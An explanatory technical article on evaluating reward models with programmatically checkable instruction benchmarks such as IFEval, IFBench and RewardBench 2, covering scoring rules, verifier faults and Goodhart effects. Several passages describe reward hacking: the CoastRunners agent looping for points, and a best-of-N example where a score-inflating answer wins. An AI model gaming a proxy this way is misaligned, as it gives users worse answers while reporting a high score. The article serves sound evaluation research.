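# Verifiable Instruction Following as a Stand-in for Alignment in Reward Model Evaluation

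## Reward models, alignment and proxies

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Developers train it on comparisons between answers so that the kinds of answer people prefer get higher scores. Research groups and companies use the scores to choose among a language model's answers or to train the language model, which is usually called the policy.

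A reward model's quality depends on how it affects the policy trained with it. One popular way to measure this quality is to test obedience to instructions that a program can check. For example, if a user asks for a tiramisu recipe with no commas, a few lines of code can check whether the answer complied. A reward model scores well if it tends to pick compliant answers, or if a policy trained with it complies more often. A high score may not be evidence of alignment, the broad property of an AI system doing what people want from it.

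### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference data. Each prompt usually comes with two answers, and people or automated judges label one "chosen" and the other "rejected" (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025, *RewardBench 2*). The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the whole text into one number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

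To connect scores with preferences, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers to the prompt $x$ have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Suppose one tiramisu recipe scores 2 and another scores 1. The formula gives $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1)$, or about 7.39 / 10.11, which is a 73% chance that a judge prefers the first recipe. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the judge's actual choice. Here the penalty is about 0.31 if the judge picked the first recipe and about 1.31 if the judge picked the second.

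The formula uses only the gap between the scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, so a score of 12 has no particular meaning on its own, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading it as the probability that an answer is correct. Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several answers, but it may not be enough for training. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and others in which the spread of the scores, and not just their order, affected how well training went.

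A preference label shows only that a judge preferred one answer to the other, and as Lambert notes, both answers in a pair can be wrong. The label also doesn't record why the judge preferred one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this causal ambiguity. Because a single pair does not reveal which quality decided the preference, the model has to rely on patterns across many similar pairs, and it tends to learn surface features that correlate with the label. If the better recipe was also the one without commas, either accuracy or compliance could explain the label. A reward model may combine the two in its single score, with a weighting that nobody chose.

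### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. If four recipes score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first one. Because the policy does not change, testing the method takes little compute. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers per prompt once and could then compare 113 reward models on the same answers.

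The other use is training, as part of what the field calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Two algorithms come up again and again:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) has the policy write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy in small, capped steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on pairs of answers, making the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one.

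PPO training normally penalizes the policy for moving too far from the model it started as. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setup in which a frozen reference copy of that model is used to compute the penalty, while the reward model provides the score. A weak penalty lets the policy optimize the score further.

Although DPO doesn't require a reward model, one can supply the preference pairs it trains on. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from a Llama model and had nine reward models score them all. For each reward model, they labelled the top-scoring answer "chosen" and drew a "rejected" one from the ranking at random, using the same random ranks for every reward model. They then trained nine policies, one on each set of pairs. Since everything except the reward model stayed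 the same, they could learn something about the reward models from differences between the trained policies. They call the trained policy's performance the "ultimate test" of a reward model, but also stress how expensive that test is, which is one reason to look for a cheaper measure.

### What alignment can mean

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, and moral values.

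If a user asks for the tiramisu recipe in under 100 words, the answer may need to do different things to align with the user's instruction, intention and interests, and with moral values. To align with the instruction, it only has to stay under 100 words. The user presumably intended a recipe short enough for a card but complete enough to cook from, so an answer that drops the mascarpone to save words would fail that intention. If the user has mentioned being pregnant, her interests call for a warning about raw eggs even if she didn't ask for one. If the user plans to hide the rum from a guest who does not drink, aligning with moral values also means considering the guest, who is not part of the conversation.

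Gabriel finds problems with nearly every possible target for alignment. Literal obedience has the problem of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In a modern example, an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against extreme literalism. Intentions are a better target, but reading them takes a wide grasp of language and culture, and people can intend things that are harmful or based on a mistake. Revealed preferences include addictions and malice, and they also adapt to circumstances, so people who have had little may have learned to want little. Better information and reasoning would remove some errors, but a well-informed person can still want to do harm. Interests are a better target, but stealing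 can be in someone's interest even if they have no right to steal. The remaining option is values, but it is hard to say which values and who gets to decide. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, instead of first trying to find the one true moral theory.

Reward models and instruction checkers correspond to different items on this list. Preference data record choices between answers, so a reward model learns something close to revealed preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that existing alignment work relies heavily on such preferences, but that an emerging consensus considers them insufficient. A program that counts words checks only the instruction. Its verdict still provides some evidence about the wider senses of alignment, because someone who sets a word limit usually means it, and a policy that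 ignores the limit has probably failed the intention too. Keeping to the limit is weaker evidence that the policy has met the intention.

Many engineers settled on a more workable definition of alignment than the six philosophical options. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic define an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. In their account, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, but also asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest assistant is accurate and calibrated, so claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. A harmless assistant avoids offence and discrimination, declines to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive advice. The researchers call these criteria subtle and ambiguous and expect them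 to conflict, as when someone wants help building a bomb to use on others.

Instruction following is part of helpfulness in this scheme, but Askell and colleagues also considered a fourth H, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as the humans intended rather than to the letter. They thought it a good candidate because failures to do what the user asked may deserve separate attention. A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) kept the triad as a pragmatic definition and raised the concern that its methods might align models only "on the surface".

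### Proxy measures and Goodhart's law

A proxy measure is a quantity people measure in place of something they care about but cannot measure directly. Nearly all language model tests rely on one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that should bring it out, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. The paper uses the term construct validity for the degree to which a score provides evidence for the claim. When verifiable instruction following is used to evaluate a reward model, the phenomenon is alignment, the task is to answer prompts that carry a checkable constraint, the metric is the share of answers that comply, and the claim is that the reward model aligned the policy.

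Many language-model benchmarks are published without evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Of the articles that defined what they meant to measure, nearly half used a contested definition, and the reviewers single out alignment benchmarks as often having this problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

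Optimizing for a weak proxy can make it a worse measure. The popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This applies to reward models because a policy is trained to maximize their scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the difference between the true objective and the proxy reward a "proxy gap", and it counts programmatic checkers as proxies, along with human and AI labels.

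*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that makes the mechanism easy to follow. A policy can give three answers to a prompt. Answers A and B each turn up 49% of the time and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Answer C turns up 2% of the time and has an acceptability of just 0.4, but it is full of some irrelevant feature that raises the score. The reward model gives 0.62 to A, 0.48 to B and 0.64 to C. On ordinary samples this looks like a useful reward model, since it ranks A above B and C hardly ever appears. Applying best-of-N to these numbers gives the following averages:

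| Answers sampled (N) | Chance that C wins | Mean reward score | Mean true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |

The score rises throughout the table. True acceptability improves at first, because the reward model is good at avoiding B, then falls below its starting level as C wins more often. This differs from overfitting, which Lambert explains makes a model do worse on new examples of the same task. Here the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score imperfectly measures acceptability.

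The example was built to go wrong, and real cases need not go this far. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), much depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors compared with how often excellent outcomes occur. More optimisation can stay useful if extreme errors are the rarer of the two, but it becomes harmful if they are common enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recounts experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that used a stronger reward model to stand in for true preference. Its score rose and then fell as optimisation increased, with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N.

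Testing a reward model with checkable instructions involves two layered proxies. The reward score stands in for what people want, and the compliance rate stands in for whether the policy gives it to them. The compliance rate is only a measure until developers use it to choose reward models or train on it directly, which makes it a target.

### The chain of inference

The reasoning from a compliance rate to a verdict on a reward model has four links, each with its own assumption:

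1. *Steering*: the reward model picks answers or trains the policy. The assumption is that its scores made the difference, and not the starting model, the training prompts or the settings. Best-of-N makes this easy to grant, because every reward model chooses from the same answers. Training makes it harder.
2. *Answering*: the policy answers the test prompts. These come from a benchmark such as IFEval, a 2023 collection of 541 prompts with checkable constraints, and the assumption is that behaviour on them resembles behaviour on what users ask.
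3. *Checking*: the verifier, the program that decides whether an answer meets its constraint, passes the answer. The assumption is that the code captures what the constraint says.
4. *Crediting*: the researcher credits the reward model with aligning the policy. The assumption is that meeting constraints is good evidence of alignment, in whichever sense of the word the researcher has in mind.

Crediting, the step from a higher pass rate to a claim about alignment, requires the largest inference. Suppose a new reward model raises a policy's pass rate from 70% to 80%, and suppose that steering, answering and checking are all in order. The researcher then knows that ten more answers in every hundred meet their constraints. To conclude anything about alignment, the researcher needs a further premise, perhaps that policies which obey checkable constraints also tend to be honest, or that reward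 models which favour compliant answers also favour sound ones. Such premises are empirical claims that experiments can test.

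## How a program checks an instruction

The checking step in that chain depends on how a benchmark words its instructions and on the code that grades the answers. The usual benchmark is IFEval, which *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents as an alternative to human raters and judge models. Human raters are slow and expensive, and judge models, which are language models that grade other models' answers, can be biased or wrong. Some instructions also lack a clear standard, since two people can disagree about whether an answer has "a funny tone". IFEval therefore contains only instructions that a short program can check.

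### The instructions and the prompts

The benchmark has 25 types of verifiable instruction in nine groups:

| Group | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word at least twice; avoid a list of words |
| Language | 1 | Answer only in Korean |
| Length | 4 | Write at least 400 words; write exactly four paragraphs |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript; leave at least seven placeholders such as [location] |
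| Detectable format | 6 | Give exactly four bullet points; put the whole answer in JSON, a format for structured data |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request word for word before answering; give two different responses |
| Letter case | 3 | Use capital letters only |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase; wrap the answer in double quotation marks |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

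Many types have slots for a number or a word, so a single type can yield many different instructions.

Simply attaching instructions to requests would cause two problems. Some combinations conflict, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words. And if every word limit had the same wording, a high score might only mean that the model handles that wording well. Zhou and colleagues dealt with both problems in four steps:

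1. They took base prompts such as "write an essay" and appended one to three randomly chosen instructions to each.
2. They showed a language model a few worked examples, had it pick out illogical prompts, and removed those.
3. They used a language model in the same way to rephrase the remaining prompts.
4. They read the rephrased prompts one by one and edited them by hand.

The 541 finished prompts include a limerick about writing a limerick, without commas, and a four-section résumé for a professional clown.

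The verifier checks only the constraint. In one example, the model must give the name of the person who built the first artificial ice rink, the location and the year in fewer than 487 words. The sample answer gives John Gamgee, London and 1876, but the program only counts the words, so a wrong name would also pass.

### Strict and loose scoring

The strict rule runs the verifier on the answer exactly as the model wrote it. For an answer $y$ and a constraint $c$,

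$$\text{strict}(y, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the program finds that } y \text{ meets } c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule rejects some answers that most people would accept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model bolds the sentence, the extra asterisks prevent a plain character comparison from finding a match.

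The loose rule runs the same verifier on eight versions of the answer and accepts it if any version passes:

$$\text{loose}(y, c) = \max_{t = 1, \dots, 8} \text{strict}(T_t(y), c)$$

The eight versions come from applying or skipping each of three edits: removing the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, deleting the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), and deleting the last line (often "Hope it helps."). One version is the unedited answer, so the loose score can never be lower than the strict score.

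Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints met across the benchmark, so a model gets partial credit for meeting one of a prompt's two constraints. IFEval has strict and loose versions of each measure, which gives four scores.

Suppose a prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe in fewer than 100 words that ends with the exact phrase "Buon appetito!" Answer A has 95 words and ends with the phrase in bold. Answer B ends with the phrase in plain text but has 103 words, including an 11-word opening line, "Sure! Here is a simple tiramisu recipe you can make tonight:"

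| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit, strict | Pass (95 words) | Fail (103 words) |
| Ending, strict | Fail (asterisks after the phrase) | Pass |
| Word limit, loose | Pass | Pass (92 words without the first line) |
| Ending, loose | Pass (without the asterisks) | Pass |
| **Instruction-level strict** | 50% | 50% |
| **Prompt-level strict** | 0% | 0% |
| **Instruction-level loose** | 100% | 100% |
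| **Prompt-level loose** | 100% | 100% |

Answer A did what the user asked, so its strict failure is a false negative. Answer B broke the word limit, so its loose pass is a false positive. Both answers fail the strict check and pass the loose one, so the scores don't show which answer followed the instruction. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem for word limits and offer the loose score as a complement to the strict one. Other constraints have the same problem. If the user asked for no commas, the loose check would miss the comma in "Sure, here it is:" because it deletes that line.

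The choice of score can matter a good deal. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the harshest measure (prompt-level strict) and 85.4% on the most lenient (instruction-level loose), while Google's PaLM 2 Small scored 43.1% and 59.1%. Later papers do not always use the same score. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses prompt-level strict accuracy on IFEval, while *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt-level loose accuracy on the newer benchmark IFBench.

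### Faulty prompts and faulty code

Some errors come from the benchmark itself. Dong and colleagues drew on their own review of IFEval and reports from other users to list revisions to 49 prompts, about 9% of the total. Most of the revisions are small. For 29 prompts about capital or lowercase letters, the verifier also required English, which the prompt had not mentioned, but a model would normally answer an English prompt in English.

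Other faults make a model fail the strict check even if it follows the prompt as closely as possible. They affect eleven prompts, 2% of the benchmark. Five of these contradict the settings of their verifier. For example, one tells the model to use the letter "o" at least six times, but the program passes only answers that use it fewer than six times. The other six contain constraints that no answer can meet together, such as repeating a request that contains commas while using no commas.

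The loose rule can pass an answer to one of the impossible prompts because it tests each constraint separately. Suppose the answer's first line is the repeated request, commas included. The rule can keep that line when it checks the repetition and delete it when it checks for commas. The answer then passes both checks, although no single version of it meets both constraints.

Verifiers can be very accurate in their developers' own tests. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which introduces another instruction benchmark, compares its verifiers' results with labels from people who had not seen those results. One verifier had been mistaking a line of code formatting for a title. After that bug was fixed, 18 of the 19 audited verifiers agreed with the human labels on every answer, with 15 to 31 answers per verifier. The exception checked whether an answer named at least two sources, and it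 wrongly failed 3 of 15 answers. A simple program would probably struggle with this kind of constraint, because what counts as naming a source is less clear-cut than what counts as a bullet point.

### IFBench and overfitting to constraint types

By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint types rather than the general skill of following constraints. Developers could have taught them those types. The paper cites the technical report for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, which describes making training data by combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

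Their answer was IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types in seven categories:

- *Count*: mention at least a given number of different people.
- *Ratio*: write two statements for every question.
- *Words*: use only words whose length is a prime number.
- *Sentence*: make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the one before.
- *Format*: put an emoji at the end of every sentence.
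- *Copy*: reproduce the words between two given positions in the prompt.
- *Custom*: complete a self-contained task, such as counting from 10 to 50 and printing only multiples of 7.

Some of IFBench's constraints came from people who described what they had tried with language models. The researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, and they kept only constraints that a Python program could check. Outside the custom category, they attached the constraints to unpublished requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Human annotators then checked that each request was compatible with its constraint, so that a request for a summary, for example, would not come with a constraint about code. IFBench has strict and loose scores, as IFEval does, and a version in which the model is given an answer and has to rewrite it to meet a constraint.

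Models scored much lower on the new constraints. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. The instruction-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B went from 74.7% to 31.3%. Much larger commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues take this gap as evidence of overfitting, but part of it could arise because the new constraints are harder. They looked for challenging constraints, and writing with prime-length words is harder than avoiding commas even for a model that has practised neither. Their training experiments are better evidence, because the test stays the same while the training changes. In one, they trained copies of a model on 29 extra constraint types, plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own, with the verifier's result as the reward. The model that practised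 all 25 IFEval types did best on IFEval, but the number of IFEval types made less difference on IFBench.

Even the numbers in the constraints mattered. In another experiment, a model was trained on one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested on another, such as limits of 1 to 20. It consistently did worse than models trained on the test range or on a wider range that included it. A model can therefore raise its IFEval score by practising the types of constraint in the test with numbers from the same range. The experiments did not measure how much of any commercial model's score came from such practice.

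### Rewording the prompts

A model could also overfit to the wording of the test. Dong and colleagues tested for this with IFEval++, which adds nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three variants rephrase the original. Three add a compatible constraint that does not count towards the score. The last three change a setting, such as replacing "at least 400 words" with "around 450 words", or put the same constraint in a different task if there is no setting to change. A model gets credit for a group of prompts only if it passes every one.

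| Prompts the model has to pass | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% | 92.1% |
| Original and 3 rephrasings | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| Original and 3 with an extra constraint | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| Original and 3 with a changed setting or task | 88.7% | 80.6% |
| All 10 | 78.4% | 71.0% |

GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, but some drop is expected even if the wording makes no difference, because passing ten prompts in a row is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance on each prompt, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that, presumably because its failures cluster on certain hard prompts. Dong and colleagues also gave Llama-3.3-70B each original prompt ten times, with some randomness in the answers, and it passed all ten attempts for 85.6% of the prompts. Repetition alone lowered its score by 6.5 points, compared with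 21.1 points for the ten different prompts, so most of the loss seems to come from the differences between the prompts.

Rephrasing hurt performance least, which suggests that models have not just memorised IFEval's sentences. They had more trouble when the numbers changed or a constraint was added, which fits Pyatkin and colleagues' result on number ranges. In a pilot test, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made the smaller Qwen3-8B fail many prompts.

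Pass rates fell much more for some constraints than for others when a model had to pass all ten prompts. Averaged over six strong models, the pass rate fell by only 3.1 points for including a title, but by 41 points, from 79.7% to 38.7%, for writing entirely in capital letters. The ranking of models also changed. Google's Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among 26 open models on IFEval and 7th on IFEval++.

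A language model wrote the new prompts and another screened them for errors, so some of the failures may come from faulty prompts. Dong and colleagues respond that GPT-5 could not have passed 78.4% of the groups if many of them were broken. That argument limits the problem to the remaining fifth or so, where some prompts may still be faulty.

### Whether the scores still separate leading models

IFEval no longer separates the best models well. The five best commercial models that Dong and colleagues tested scored between 93.3% and 95.9%. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B led the 64 models listed on LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, with 95.0%. For a score near 95% on 541 prompts, the usual margin of sampling error is about two points in either direction, and the eleven prompts that penalize obedience add another two points. A one-point lead over another model therefore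 means very little.

IFBench scores have more room to improve, but the top scores are also close together. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The 0.4-point gap is about one prompt out of 300, while the margin of error is roughly four points. The benchmark is more useful for comparing the leaders with other models. Yoon and colleagues found substantial differences among the frontier models they tested in 2026, although the models that met more constraints tended to answer the underlying requests less well.

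Top scores are now above 80%, whereas GPT-4.1 scored below 50% in 2025. Models may have become better at following precise instructions in general, or developers may have trained them on similar constraints, as happened with IFEval. Distinguishing between these explanations would require another set of constraints that nobody has trained on.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, suggests that leading models still have difficulty with constraints that apply to a whole answer. Models wrote documents under a mix of constraints, some checked by a program and others by a judge. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each constraint applied to one section, but 0.71 when the constraints applied to the whole document, as they do in IFEval and IFBench. The best of the nine main models reached only 0.84 on the whole-document tasks. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, matched GPT-5.5's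 0.71 and beat the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 0.66. Skill at these tasks evidently does not track a model's general ability very closely.

### What the method does well

A program always grades the same answer the same way, so research groups can compare results directly. For this reason, *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), a project on models for economic research, uses IFEval instead of a judge model. It reports all four scores and uses the benchmark's default settings, which turn off random sampling so that others can reproduce the results.

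Checking also takes little compute. The verifier makes no further calls to a language model, so nearly all of the cost comes from generating the answers. Artificial Analysis reports that the cheapest model on its IFBench list costs less than a cent per task. IFEval++ needs ten times as many answers as IFEval, but checking them still takes almost no compute.

Using a program instead of a judge model removes a source of error. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge model with human annotators and got an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Their judge had the harder task of deciding whether a section covered the right content, so judges may be more reliable on simpler tasks. But a few lines of code can check a word count, so there is no reason to accept that much disagreement for this kind of instruction.

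The results are also easy to interpret. A developer can see that a model handles titles but fails at letter counts, and can read the failed answers to find out why. A single rating from 1 to 10 would not provide that information.

Finally, people do make requests of this kind. Someone filling in a form may have a character limit, and someone feeding an answer into another program may need valid JSON. Dong and colleagues call meeting the constraints a necessary but not sufficient condition for following the whole prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues give "only answer with yes or no" as a typical example of what users add, but concede that many real constraints are not easy to check and that some of IFBench's may seem contrived. Goldstein and colleagues add that the constraints in IFEval and IFBench mostly concern wording and formatting and have little to do with the task. A user can clearly ask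 for section 2.1 of a report in French and the rest in English, but both benchmarks apply every constraint to the whole answer.

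## How reward models are scored on checkable instructions

Because a reward model does not write answers, researchers test it by collecting several answers to the same prompt, using a verifier to mark which ones meet the constraint, and comparing those marks with the reward model's scores. On the instruction "use no commas", a reward model does well if it tends to score answers without commas higher than answers with them. This test does not require training a policy.

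In 2024, Frick and colleagues included the method in their benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a subset named Precise Instruction Following, or Precise IF. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to constraints that a program cannot check.

| | PPE, IFEval part | Precise IF | IF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 512 sets of 32 answers | 160 sets of 4 answers | 842 sets of about 7 answers |
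| Source of the labels | Verifier | Verifier, plus a manual check of quality | People, plus verifiers for some instructions |
| Output | Pairwise accuracy, area under the ROC curve, best-of-K curve | Share of sets in which the compliant answer scores highest | Correlation between two rankings |
| Result of random scoring | 50% accuracy | 25% | 0 |

### PPE

PPE's correctness set reuses five tests with automatic grading. Four cover general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth is IFEval. Frick and colleagues built the IFEval part in five steps:

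1. They drew 500 prompts at random for each of four language models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Before each prompt they put the sentence "It is extremely important that you follow all instructions exactly."
2. Each model wrote 32 answers to each of its prompts, or 16,000 answers per model.
3. The IFEval verifier marked every answer correct or incorrect.
4. They dropped a prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the model's answers were correct, because such a prompt leaves a reward model little to choose between.
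5. They kept 128 of the remaining prompts per model, which gives 512 sets of 32 answers.

The reward model then scores all the answers. To calculate pairwise accuracy, the benchmark takes five pairs from each set, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and counts how often the correct answer scores higher.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) uses all the answers at once. The benchmark first rescales the scores in each set so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher rescaled score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5.

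The best-of-K curve imitates best-of-N sampling, with K in place of N. For each K from 1 to 32, the benchmark draws K answers from a set, finds the one with the highest reward score, and looks up the verifier's mark. The curve shows the average mark:

$$B(K) = \mathbb{E}_{S_K}\left[\,g\left(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} \hat{R}(s)\right)\right]$$

Here $S_K$ is the random draw of K answers, $\hat{R}$ is the reward score, and $g$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

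An invented example with four answers instead of 32 shows how these measures can diverge. The prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe without commas.

| Answer | Verifier | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: detailed recipe with commas | Fail | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B: detailed recipe without commas | Pass | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C: brief recipe without commas | Pass | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D: brief recipe with commas | Fail | 0.2 | 0.2 |

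There are four ways to pair a passing answer with a failing one. Model X orders two of the four pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 50%, and model Y orders three correctly, for 75%. The best-of-K curves are much further apart:

| K | Model X | Model Y | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The two models disagree only about the order of A and B, but the user gets whichever answer is ranked first. With model X, drawing more answers makes the results worse, because answer A is more likely to appear and the model ranks it first whenever it does. Frick and colleagues therefore report each curve's maximum and its value at K = 32, along with the average squared gap to a perfect choice.

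On the real IFEval data, the nine dedicated reward models in the main results had pairwise accuracies between 0.54 and 0.64. A naive verbosity baseline, which favours longer answers, reached 0.52. Language models acting as judges did no better than the reward models, scoring 0.56 to 0.58. The same nine reward models scored between 0.63 and 0.79 on the mathematics problems. Athene-RM-70B, the best of them overall, scored 0.79 on mathematics but 0.62 on IFEval.

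The other two measures gave similar results. The highest AUC on IFEval was 0.605, compared with 0.511 for the verbosity baseline, and the highest best-of-K score was 0.658, compared with 0.539. With 2,560 pairs, the margin of error on accuracy is about two percentage points if the pairs are independent, and up to four if the five pairs from each set carry no more information than one. A reward model with an accuracy of 0.54 may therefore be no better than the baseline, but the top models, at 0.63 and 0.64, are clearly better.

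IFEval's faults carry over slightly into these labels. The filter in step 4 probably removes the prompts that no answer can satisfy. It might keep some of the five prompts whose verifier contradicts the written instruction. For those prompts, PPE would mark an answer correct when it violates the instruction.

These results describe reward models from 2024, although researchers still use the data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for example, reports results for its own method on PPE's correctness set.

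### Precise IF

To get prompts that developers had not already seen in other tests, Malik and colleagues took unreleased requests from WildChat and added constraints from IFBench's list. Five strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the answers. The researchers ran the verifiers on these answers, then grouped one passing answer with three failing ones for each of 160 prompts.

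In one item, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four answers trace the word to the Greek *politikos*, so a reward model can't use the content to choose between them. To get the item right, it has to give the highest score to the one answer that ends every sentence with an emoji.

Random scoring gets 25% with four answers, compared with 50% with two, which leaves more room between a guess and a good score. Language models can also be tested as judges. The researchers tried both having them pick the best of the four answers and having them rate each one from 1 to 10, and reported whichever method worked better. Ratings often produced ties, which earned partial credit.

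The subset was difficult for most models. The main results cover the 21 models with the best overall scores on RewardBench 2, and 13 of them scored between 35% and 47% on this subset. The highest score was 66.3%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Larger models had no advantage. Of two reward models trained on the same data, the one built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 44.4% and the one built from the 70B version scored 41.9%.

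Wen and colleagues later ran Precise IF on newer models, mostly as judges that compared the answers two at a time:

| Model | Role | 2025 results | 2026 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 41.9% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 61.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 41.9% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Judge | – | 79.4% |
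| GPT-5 mini | Judge | – | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Judge | – | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Judge | – | 29.4% |

The newer judges have overtaken the best reward model from 2025. Judges cost more to run, however, because they write text for every comparison.

With only 160 items, small differences mean little. The usual 95% margin of error for a score $p$ on $n$ items is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

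For a score of 40%, the margin of error is 7.6 points, so the model's true rate could plausibly be between 32% and 48%. Most of the 13 models in the middle group are therefore hard to tell apart, but Skywork's lead over them is far too large to be due to chance. Comparing models on the same items can be somewhat more precise than this margin suggests, but not precise enough to rank models one or two points apart.

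The problem gets worse if researchers use some of the items for development. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops evaluation guidelines for judge models, set aside 100 cases from each subset to do this. That left only 60 Precise IF items for testing, and the margin of error around a score of 40% grew to 12 points. The reported results average three runs, which reduces randomness from the judge's answers but does not make up for the missing items.

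### When the compliant answer is the worse one

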